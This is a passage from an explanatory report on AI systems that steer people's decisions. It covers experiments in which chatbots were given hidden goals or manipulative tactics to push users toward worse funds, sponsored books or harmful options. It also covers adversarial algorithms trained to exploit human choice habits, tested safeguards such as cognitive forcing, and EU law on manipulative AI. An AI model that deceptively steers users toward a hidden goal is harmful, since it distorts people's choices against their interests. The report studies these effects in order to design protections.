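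### A goal, or a goal and a set of tactics

Akbulut and colleagues compared their two forms of steering, a hidden goal alone and a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others turned over information cards. Both groups then marked their position again and had a chance to act on it.

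The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a slanted conversation with slanted static text and can't show how either compares with balanced information. In the table, "switched sides" means the share of people who started against the promoted option and ended in favour of it, calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot with a goal and manipulative tactics |
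|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up a bonus for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had a clear advantage over the cards in finance. In policy it changed more opinions and won more petition signatures, but the difference in donations was not significant. In health the chatbot given only a goal did no better than the cards, while the one given tactics changed more minds but led hardly anyone to spend more money. The finance bonus is an imperfect measure of whether people followed the chatbot's advice, because they staked it on whatever plan they chose, even if the plan went against that advice.

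Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and poorly informed. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's safety training may have caused this. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive, because they looked like reviews from other users, while the finance cards looked like analysts' notes.

Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, participants in India hardened their existing views less often but were more willing to act. A test in one country is therefore a poor guide to results in another. The comparisons don't show that chatbots steer people more easily in India, because they combined the chatbot groups with the card groups, and the policies, funds and payments varied between countries.

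Another model checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the chatbot's replies when its instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8 percent when they gave only a goal. The extra cues made little difference to how many people switched sides. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while maligning others and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. This doesn't prove that fear backfires, because a chatbot might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. The counts are rough, since the model that made them agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of the difficult cases.

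Sabour, Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with 233 people and GPT-4o in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Participants played a fictional person with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend, and rated one good and three harmful options before and after talking to the chatbot. On emotional problems, they moved to a harmful option in 12.8 percent of cases with a neutral chatbot, 42.3 percent with one that had a hidden goal, and 41.5 percent with one that also had a list of psychological tactics. On purchases, they did so in about 60 percent of cases with either of the chatbots that had a hidden goal, compared with 28 or 36 percent with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures).

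Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to steer users, but even their chatbot without the list had a profile of the user's personality and instructions to consider the weaknesses associated with it. The fund experiment is better evidence for this conclusion because its chatbot had neither and still misled many people.

### Disclosure, labels and what people noticed

In the bookshop, the sponsored books' share fell from 61.2 to 55.5 percent when a warning and "Sponsored" labels were added. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 12 points, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat. The share was still well above the 26.8 percent seen with placement alone. Some chatbots presented the sponsorship as a point in the book's favour.

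The sponsored books were as good as the others, so following the advice despite the label was not necessarily a mistake. The fund experiment tested disclosure more fairly, because following bad advice always cost money. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, standing in for the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on what the investors chose. They followed the chatbot's advice as closely as investors who had heard nothing about a bank.

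However, the notice didn't say which fund would earn the bonus, so investors couldn't tell which advice to discount. Some investors may also have been happy to help another participant earn a bonus. The result shows that a vague notice about a conflict of interest does little. A specific notice, such as "The bank earns more if you choose fund A", might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

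Few people noticed the steering for themselves. Of those who talked to the openly persuasive bookshop chatbot, 22.3 percent reported any bias, compared with 14.6 percent when it hid its intent. Those who became suspicious correctly identified the favoured books in 80 and 68 percent of cases, respectively. The low scores for identifying promoted books therefore come mainly from people who suspected nothing. The 35.1 percent among people who saw labels may be too low, because someone who read an open label may not have thought of it as bias and would then have scored zero.

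Some participants brought up hidden motives even though Sabour and colleagues did not ask about them. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2 percent did so after talking to the chatbot with a hidden goal and 28.9 percent after talking to the one that also had a list of tactics. The tactics therefore seem to have made people more suspicious without steering more of them to harmful options. In the fund experiment, although many investors had lost money, they rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

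### Algorithms that learn people's habits

Language models learn ways of persuading from their training text, but an algorithm can also learn to steer people directly from records of their choices. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to simulate how people behave in a simple task. They then trained an adversary against the simulated person, rewarding it whenever that person showed the target behaviour. The adversary also succeeded against real people in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and dealing with another player.

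A made-up game shows how such an adversary could work. A player repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and the rules require each button to have a prize behind it equally often. People tend to repeat a choice that has just won them a prize. To steer the player towards the left button, the adversary puts prizes behind it when the player is likely to press it. It puts prizes behind the right button when the player is about to press left, so the player never sees them. The player comes to prefer the left button, even though the adversary follows the rules and tells no lies.

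This is exploitation in the sense used here, and nobody has to know the name of the bias, because the adversary finds the pattern by trial and error. *Learning to Lie*, a 2025 study, extends the idea to advice. It found that a misleading AI adviser significantly lowered the scores of human teams when the adviser used a model learned from data, but not when it used one based on psychological theory.

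The method depends on many repeated choices with quick feedback, which simple games provide but a single decision about surgery doesn't. A hospital system could still learn this way over time if its developer trained it on records of which alert wordings doctors accepted.

### Are biases the channel at all?

The chatbot experiments show that steering works, but they give less support to the idea that it works through biases such as anchoring and framing. If people favoured whatever came first, putting sponsored books at the top should have sold many more of them, but it didn't. However, the chatbots showed only five books at a time, so customers could easily look at all of them. Order might matter more to someone hurrying through a long list.

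The fund experiment is a more direct test because participants had an obvious shortcut, which was to choose the fund with the lower fee. Fund B's management fee was 3 percent and fund A's was 9 percent, and unaided participants mostly chose B whether or not it was better for them. They were right 87.7 percent of the time when B was the better fund and 28.1 percent of the time when A was.

In this experiment, the neutral chatbot had its largest effects, good and bad, when it argued against people's first inclination, which was to use this shortcut and choose B. Promoting A raised the share of correct choices from 28.1 to 74.4 percent among people who should have chosen A, and lowered it from 87.7 to 48.4 percent among people who should have chosen B. The chatbot did much less damage when it exploited the shortcut by promoting B to people who should have chosen A. Their share of correct choices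 fell from 28.1 to 15.8 percent, but most of them would have made that mistake anyway.

The content of the conversations also suggests that the chatbots persuaded people through argument. They discussed the funds' fees in 90.8 percent of conversations and seldom appealed to their own authority. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. The gap between AI and human advisers shrank from 12.2 points to 2.2 when they adjusted for this rating, but only to 6.3 when they also adjusted for language style. GPT-5 mini was partly judging its own work, but ratings by a Claude model gave similar results. The ratings do little to explain why the arguments worked, and a persuasive argument for the worse fund must have left something out or got something wrong.

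Participants also had good reason to listen to the chatbot. They didn't know that it had instructions to promote one fund, and a chatbot without such instructions would almost always have given them the right answer. Even a perfectly rational person can be misled in this position. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows what the prosecutor wants, whereas these participants were deceived about the chatbot's purpose, which may have mattered more than any bias.

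Bias may still affect how people respond to selective emphasis. If a chatbot lists the drawbacks of one option but not those of another, a careful reader would ask about the missing ones. Readers who forget to ask will judge the options by the information they were given. The weak effect of the "Sponsored" labels fits this explanation, since people who knew that the chatbot was promoting certain books hardly discounted what it said about them.

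None of the chatbot experiments kept the facts the same and varied only their presentation, so they can't show how much of the effect came from bias. The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted don't include framing, anchoring, order or defaults. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same drawbacks of both options, but put one option's drawbacks beside its name and the other's at the end of the text. Any difference in choices would come from emphasis alone.

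### From a conversation to a summary

A chatbot has advantages over a written summary. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) points out that a chatbot can draw out what a person wants during the conversation and use it to suggest a purchase, while search ads and product rankings can rely only on past data. A chatbot can also answer objections as they come up, whereas the writer of a summary has to guess what the reader will doubt.

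A summary often contains no advice either. In the fund experiment, advisers who made a clear recommendation were about 35 percentage points more likely to succeed than those who didn't, though this too is a correlation. A record summary that only lists findings would probably influence people less than a chatbot that tells them what to choose. A system that ranks treatments or recommends one is closer to the chatbots in these experiments.

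Conversation may matter less than it seems. Most investors in the fund experiment sent a single message, so they received something close to a one-off recommendation, written for someone with their payment and a choice between these two funds. In the health experiments, one-sided cards changed as many minds as a chatbot with the same goal. The two strategies that best predicted success in the bookshop were adding caveats to the rival books and describing them flatly, and neither requires a conversation. A generated comparison of treatments could use only true statements and still give the favoured treatment a full paragraph and each of the others a single line with its side effects.

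The readers may differ more than the formats do. Participants chose among invented funds, unfamiliar books and made-up supplements, so they knew little that could help them judge what the system told them. A cardiologist can fill in what a one-line description of a familiar drug leaves out, but is less able to do so when the summary covers a patient's kidney disease or a drug that came on the market last month.

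## Tests of ways to protect the reader

Designers can try to protect readers by changing the content of the output, the way people work with it, or what people know about their own biases. Researchers have tested all three, mostly by measuring how often members of the public followed wrong advice. They have less often tested whether rewording the same facts still changes people's decisions.

### Showing gains and losses together

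An obvious remedy for a framing effect is to give the reader both frames. For the invented heart patient, a summary could replace its sentences about survival and death with a table:

| Of 100 similar patients | Operation | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after a month | 95 | 100 |
| Dead within a month | 5 | 0 |
| Alive after five years | 70 | 60 |
| Dead within five years, including the first month | 30 | 40 |

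The words "including the first month" prevent the misreading that Macchi and Zulato found in the lung cancer problem. Every figure is also out of 100, because people tend to notice the number of cases and neglect the total. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 of every 100, although the second risk is almost twice as large.

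The table gives absolute risks. A company selling the operation might prefer to say that it cuts five-year deaths by 25 percent, which is true but sounds like a larger benefit than 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients. A 2011 review by Akl and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found that people judged benefits to be larger and were more easily persuaded when they read relative reductions than when they read absolute ones.

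Showing both frames doesn't guarantee a neutral result, because readers may settle on one of them. Armstrong and colleagues (2002) showed people survival curves, mortality curves or both, and asked whether they would have preventive surgery. Those who saw only mortality curves understood the figures less well than the other two groups did, and fewer of them chose surgery. A designer should therefore test the combined version as well.

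Patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a patient's options, often use these formats. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 trials found that people who used them knew more about their options and judged the risks more accurately than people given usual care. The aids often include exercises to help patients work out what matters to them, so the review doesn't show how much the balanced figures contributed. Doctors reading a summary between appointments also have less time than most of these patients had.

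A fixed table is probably more dependable than telling the model to be balanced, since such instructions often failed in the audit by Alessa and colleagues. But someone still has to choose which outcomes the table includes.

### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist, that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a note when the AI was unsure. The others had to click to see the suggestion, answer before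 seeing it or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Picking out the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those meals, calculated from the table, was about 72 percent with immediate suggestions and 67 percent with forcing.

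Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface based on users' preferences could therefore choose a less protective one.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding thought. The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among those people and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest. The second increase could be due to chance. But both groups picked out the right ingredient much more often, rising from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent, respectively.

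The choice of prompt also affects accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on people checking AI-written plans and drafts for errors. Participants were most accurate when a prompt made them consider the AI's assumptions. Those who got a "what if" prompt were less accurate than those who got no prompt. The prompts did not significantly change how often people doubted correct work.

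### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Explanations meant to help people catch an AI's mistakes often fail to do so. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with a visual explanation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem because it fixes people's attention on one answer. He proposes that systems give the evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person. He intends this for important, infrequent decisions, where people have time to weigh the evidence.

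Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Their system calculated how strongly each fact about a house supported each price:

> weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the price is right ÷ probability of the fact if it is wrong)

Suppose 60 percent of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20 percent of the others. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so being old counts as evidence for a low price. If the ratio were below 1, being old would count as evidence against a low price.

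One group saw the system's prediction with the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices. The researchers chose 12 houses so that the system was wrong on half of them.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
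| Disagreed with the system when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Participants who saw evidence on every price also gave slightly more accurate probabilities, and they took no longer. But the system was wrong half the time, which favours any design that makes people less likely to agree with it. Compared with showing a prediction, showing evidence on every price prevented about 21 wrong agreements per 100 wrong predictions and caused about 7 wrong disagreements per 100 correct ones. Even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had then found the right price, evidence would lead to more correct answers only if the system was wrong more than about 24 percent of the time.

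Evidence can also mislead. For one house, every fact favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All participants in a follow-up study chose medium, but the price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the framework in a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about a person, such as age and education, and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, though those who got only a recommendation had the best average score and those who had to click to see the evidence had the worst. People took about 41 seconds per case with a recommendation or no help, and between 52 and 57 seconds when evidence was available. Only 63 percent of those who had to click for the evidence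 opened it in every round.

The AI in this experiment would have been wrong about 5 of the 20 people if it had given yes-or-no answers. That is close to the break-even rate calculated from the housing experiment, so the lack of a clear benefit isn't surprising. The evidence may also have worked much like a recommendation, because readers can often tell which answer a system favours by comparing the strength of the evidence on each side. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the facts on average, and those in every AI group mentioned two or fewer.

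### The same accuracy with different errors

Two designs can produce the same number of correct decisions but different kinds of mistake. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. To measure how much evidence people needed before they said yes, they used a formula from signal detection theory:

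> threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often people say yes when the theme is present, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't. Z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. With a lower threshold, people say yes on weaker evidence.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, a difference that could be due to chance. People also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

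The unaided threshold was about 1.16. For someone with average ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart (for example, a score of 1 on the usual scale), lowering the threshold by 0.19 would raise false alarms from about 5 to 7 percent and hits from about 25 to 32 percent. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. But the unaided participants seem to have said no too readily, so a lower threshold would be an improvement for many purposes. It would be harmful in a police investigation, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person. The gap between 0.19 and 0.09 is small compared with the margins of error, so this experiment is only weak evidence that removing the recommendation protects people's threshold.

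### Feedback on the reader's own reasoning

Another approach is to have people explain their plan before the AI comments on it. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested this with 21 people, most of them experienced investors, who managed an imaginary portfolio of funds. At one stage, the AI recommended funds to buy or sell. At another, participants wrote down their planned trades and the reasons for them, and the AI inserted comments on risks and gaps.

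| Measure | Recommendations | Comments on own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Trades attributed to the AI | 45% | 23% |
| Confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Said the AI gave new insights | 67% | 52% |

Participants spent about eight of the extra nine minutes writing. The two figures for the AI's influence aren't directly comparable, because the 45 percent includes every trade the AI had recommended, even any that the person would have made anyway, while the 23 percent includes only departures from a written plan. Portfolios became a little more diversified with both versions, and participants were evenly split on which they preferred. The researchers reported only descriptive results because there were so few participants.

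Lower confidence may help if people had been overconfident. But an AI that reads someone's reasoning first may repeat it, as the system in Everett and colleagues' trial repeated doctors' diagnoses.

### Correcting for the cases that came before

A person who reviews many cases in a row may also anchor on their own earlier decisions. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for this in 26,174 admissions decisions by 117 reviewers for a graduate programme. The longer it had been since a reviewer last accepted someone, the less likely they were to accept the next applicant (a correlation of −0.25). Echterhoff et al. interpret this as anchoring, but a mixture of strict and lenient reviewers would produce the same pattern, because strict reviewers have longer runs of rejections. Reviewers could also choose the order in which they read the files.

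Their first remedy corrects decisions afterwards. It assumes that a reviewer is more likely to be anchored after a long run of rejections, and uses a separate prediction model to change some of the decisions at those points. This raised agreement with the admissions committee's final decisions by about 2 percentage points, but the correlation only moved to −0.24. The prediction model was trained on the committee's decisions and matched them 98 percent of the time, so substituting its answers would tend to raise agreement whether or not anyone was anchored. As published, the rule can also change rejections to acceptances but can't change acceptances to rejections.

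The second remedy changes the order of the cases. Echterhoff and colleagues considered a trial on real applicants unethical, so they asked 90 online workers to read product reviews and say whether they were interested in each product. Alternating strong and weak reviews raised agreement with the original star ratings by 3 points compared with a random order. An algorithm that estimated how anchored each person was and chose the next review accordingly raised agreement by 7 points. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because someone can fairly have no interest in a book that another reader gave five stars.

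Reordering cases adds no work for the reviewer, which is an advantage over cognitive forcing. But a hospital has to see urgent patients first, which limits how it can reorder them. A system that alternates strong and weak cases also has to rate them beforehand, and a reviewer who noticed the pattern could guess a case's rating from its position.

### Warnings and training

UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), an article for designers, concludes that training people to trust their own judgement won't overcome anchoring while an AI recommendation is in view. It cites research in which people's judgements still moved towards a number they knew was arbitrary and had been told to ignore. In the trial by BIT, too, people anchored on a number they knew was random, and the reflective chatbot didn't significantly reduce the effect.

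People who know about a bias still can't tell how far it has moved them. Suppose a doctor sees the heart patient's outdated score of 12 percent and then puts the risk at 8 percent. Even if the doctor knows about anchoring and suspects that 8 is too high, they can't tell whether they would otherwise have said 7 or 4, so they could correct too little or too much. It is more effective to remove the old score, or to label it as replaced and put it after the current estimate.

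General warnings are even less suited to AI advice, which people should often follow. A notice to "beware of anchoring" doesn't identify which advice is wrong. The warning that Vaccaro and Waldo attached to risk scores made no significant difference to accuracy. "Sponsored" labels had at most a small effect in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

Evidence on longer training is mixed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which teaching medical students to use cognitive forcing strategies didn't reduce their diagnostic errors. It also cites studies, including one by Morewedge and colleagues, that found benefits lasting up to eight weeks.

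### What eye doctors thought of three safeguards

Bach and colleagues asked specialists at a Danish hospital how safeguards would fit into their work. The doctors examined photographs of diabetic patients' eyes with an AI system that coloured each image green, yellow or red according to how many signs of damage it found. When every image was green, doctors spent about 5 seconds on each instead of 15. The system looked for only two signs of disease, and one doctor recalled a green image that showed a large tumour.

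The researchers built a prototype with three safeguards and showed it to six of the hospital's eye doctors. The prototype hid the colours until the doctor had made an assessment. Doctors who found something abnormal had to write down why, and those who found nothing saw any abnormality the AI had marked.

With ten images per patient, losing the green shortcut could add about 100 seconds for each healthy patient, or 100 minutes over a day with 60 such patients. Doctors who relied on the colours for a quick overview disliked losing them, while those who rarely used the system didn't mind. Some doctors felt the written justification repeated work they already did in the patient's record.

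Four of the six thought the AI's contrary findings would be the most useful safeguard, since a tired doctor could miss something. But several felt that the system would be checking them when they should be checking it, and one compared this to a janitor lecturing an executive. Three doubted that any of the safeguards could make them more accurate. All six thought the safeguards could be useful for training less experienced colleagues.

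The study recorded opinions and didn't measure whether the safeguards worked. Its clearest lesson is that busy doctors may avoid or rush through a safeguard that slows every case. Bach and colleagues suggest switching safeguards on periodically. A hospital could also reserve them for difficult cases, though it would need a reliable way to identify those. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) raises a similar concern about giving evidence for and against each option, which takes the reader more effort than a recommendation.

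### A test before release

Before any patient is affected, a developer can test whether a summary's presentation changes clinicians' decisions. For example, the developer could recruit clinicians like those who will use the system, randomly give each of them one of the two invented summaries of the heart patient's record, and ask whether they would recommend the operation.

Suppose about half would recommend it, and the developer wants to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. The number of clinicians needed for each version is roughly

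> 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares recommending the operation after each version. The figure 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none (the significance level). With shares of 45 and 55 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390 clinicians per version. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,570 per version, and a 20-point difference only about 95.

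The developer should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, because a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. Suppose the limit is 10 points. With 390 clinicians per version, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. If the observed difference is 6 points, the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 13. This result isn't significant, but the summaries still fail the test because a difference above 10 points remains plausible. If the observed difference is 2 points, the range is −5 to 9, so the summaries pass.

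Even if the wording made no difference, a test with 390 clinicians per version would have only about a 60 percent chance of meeting this standard. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 525 clinicians per version.

To find out which difference between the summaries matters, the developer could test three features at once with the same 780 clinicians: whether the outdated score comes first, whether the figures count deaths or survivors, and whether the summary describes the tablets as something to give up. These features combine into eight versions, each read by about 98 people. Half the clinicians would see each form of each feature, so every comparison would still have 390 people on each side. This works best if the effect of one feature doesn't depend much on the others.

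Tests should take place under conditions that resemble ordinary work. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave 1,648 people classic decision problems through a chatbot. Some participants first had a short, easy conversation, while others had one that required them to keep track of several linked facts. The harder conversation strengthened framing and status quo effects in some of the problems. A test on rested clinicians reviewing a single record could therefore miss an effect that appears at the end of a shift. Pilli and Nallur also found that language models could reproduce some of these patterns, so a developer might use models to identify wordings that may bias readers before testing them on people.

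The records should describe close cases, and the developer should use several, since one patient's case is weak evidence about others. If some records have a known right answer, it helps to count missed problems and false alarms separately, as Benk and Miller did.

If 58 percent recommend the operation after reading one version and 46 percent after reading the other, the decision is sensitive to presentation. The result doesn't show which version is right, because both contain the same facts and there is no reason to think the correct share is 58 percent, 46 percent or halfway between. The choice depends partly on whether this patient would accept a higher risk of dying in the next month for a better chance of being alive in five years. To judge the versions, the developer would need an outside standard, such as the choices of patients who have had time and help to think the decision through.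 A summary that passes the test could still be bad, because both versions could leave out the same important fact.

### What to record after release

A system can change after it passes testing, for instance when a supplier updates the model. A hospital should therefore keep the exact output each clinician saw, including its order and any preselected option, together with the version of the model and its instructions. It should also record the decision, the time taken, whether the clinician opened the underlying record, any reason for overriding the system and what later happened to the patient.

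Agreement with the system in these records doesn't by itself show that the system influenced the decision. For numerical estimates, weight of advice is a better measure of influence. For other decisions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Asking for a first answer in every case would take time, but a hospital could ask in a small random sample of cases.

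The hospital could also keep randomly assigning one of two approved versions of the summary in a small share of cases. If decisions started to differ between the versions after an update, the hospital would know that the presentation had begun to matter more. It should look separately at cases where the system was right and where it was wrong, since a fall in overall agreement with the system could mean that clinicians were catching more errors or ignoring more good advice.

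## What laws and professional standards require

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law specifically about outputs that are accurate but slanted, so regulators have to rely on broader rules about manipulation, medical devices, consumer protection and conflicts of interest. Some of these rules concern the designer's intent, others the effect on people, and others the format of the information.

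### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
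- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and that the European Parliament pressed for the wider wording. The fullest official explanation of the terms is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes these guidelines as non-binding, so courts may read the Act differently. The Commission favours a narrow reading because the fines are high.

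The Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases, but no human has to intend the manipulation. A system may learn it from its training data or from human feedback. The ban could therefore cover the system in the earlier example, which drifted towards alarming summaries because doctors rated them higher. It doesn't cover incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. A developer would presumably argue that any drift was incidental.

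True statements can also qualify. The Commission recommends drawing on EU consumer law, under which accurate information may be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision. It also cites a 2024 judgment about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside personal loans. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the judgement of even an "average consumer", the reasonably well-informed and careful person consumer law uses as its benchmark.

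Authorities can establish distortion by using scientific knowledge and evidence about the system to show that it is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets. They don't have to show that anyone changed their mind. Experiments like those in earlier sections could serve as evidence. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of those affected. The harm can fall on someone other than the person the system influenced, so a summary that misleads a doctor and harms a patient could qualify.

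Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Ordinary susceptibility to framing or anchoring doesn't count, so "exploit" has a narrower meaning there than in the rest of this report. The Commission would include people who are over-indebted but not people who are merely lonely. Authorities must show that the system distorted the behaviour of someone in the vulnerable group, so the rule gives a frail patient little protection if the system influenced only the doctor. Authorities don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision.

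### Two slanted summaries under the ban

Suppose a bank's chatbot summarises two ways to borrow €10,000 at 9 percent interest. Over three years, the borrower would pay about €318 a month and €1,450 in total interest. Over six years, the figures are about €180 and €2,980. The bank earns more from the longer loan, so it instructs the chatbot to open with the €180 monthly payment and leave the total cost until the last line.

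The instruction would be good evidence of a manipulative technique. Distortion would be harder to prove, because borrowers can read the total cost and some sensibly prefer a lower monthly payment. The case would probably fail on harm. The Commission considers how many people a system affects, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be significant, and the longer loan costs about €1,530 more over six years. The case would be stronger if the bank had aimed the summary at people who were already deep in debt.

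Consumer law offers the borrower a better route because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. An authority would only have to show that the presentation was misleading and likely to change an average consumer's decision. Separate consumer credit rules require lenders to provide a standard form that includes the total amount payable, but borrowers may read only the chatbot's summary.

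The treatment case fails at a different point. Suppose an insurer gets a hospital's system to use the first of the two invented heart summaries, which discourages surgery. In a trial, 46 percent of doctors recommend the operation after reading it, compared with 58 percent for the other version. If patients follow this advice, 12 more in every 100 get tablets instead of surgery. On the record's figures, that means about 0.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients in the first month but 1.2 more within five years.

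Death is clearly significant harm, but linking any particular death to the summary would be difficult. Of the 54 patients per 100 who get tablets after the slanted version, 42 would have got them anyway, assuming that the summary moved no doctor towards surgery. So the chance that the summary changed the treatment of any one of those 54 is 12 ÷ 54, or about 22 percent. An authority could argue instead that the system as a whole was likely to cause harm, but it would then have to defend 58 percent as the undistorted rate of surgery, although the other summary is one-sided too. The insurer could also reply that some patients would rather avoid the early risk of surgery.

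If a template that listed entries by date had produced the same summary, there would probably be no manipulative technique. Consumer law would not readily help either, because the reader is a doctor at work rather than a consumer.

### The duty to keep overseers aware

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions automation bias by name, but not framing or anchoring.

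The duty isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses, including law enforcement and the administration of justice, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the delayed uses. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

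Article 14 may end up not applying directly to medical software. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of medical device law that would also amend the AI Act's product list. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), medical devices would move to the part of the list for products regulated mainly by product-specific law. The July 2026 amendments moved only machinery there.

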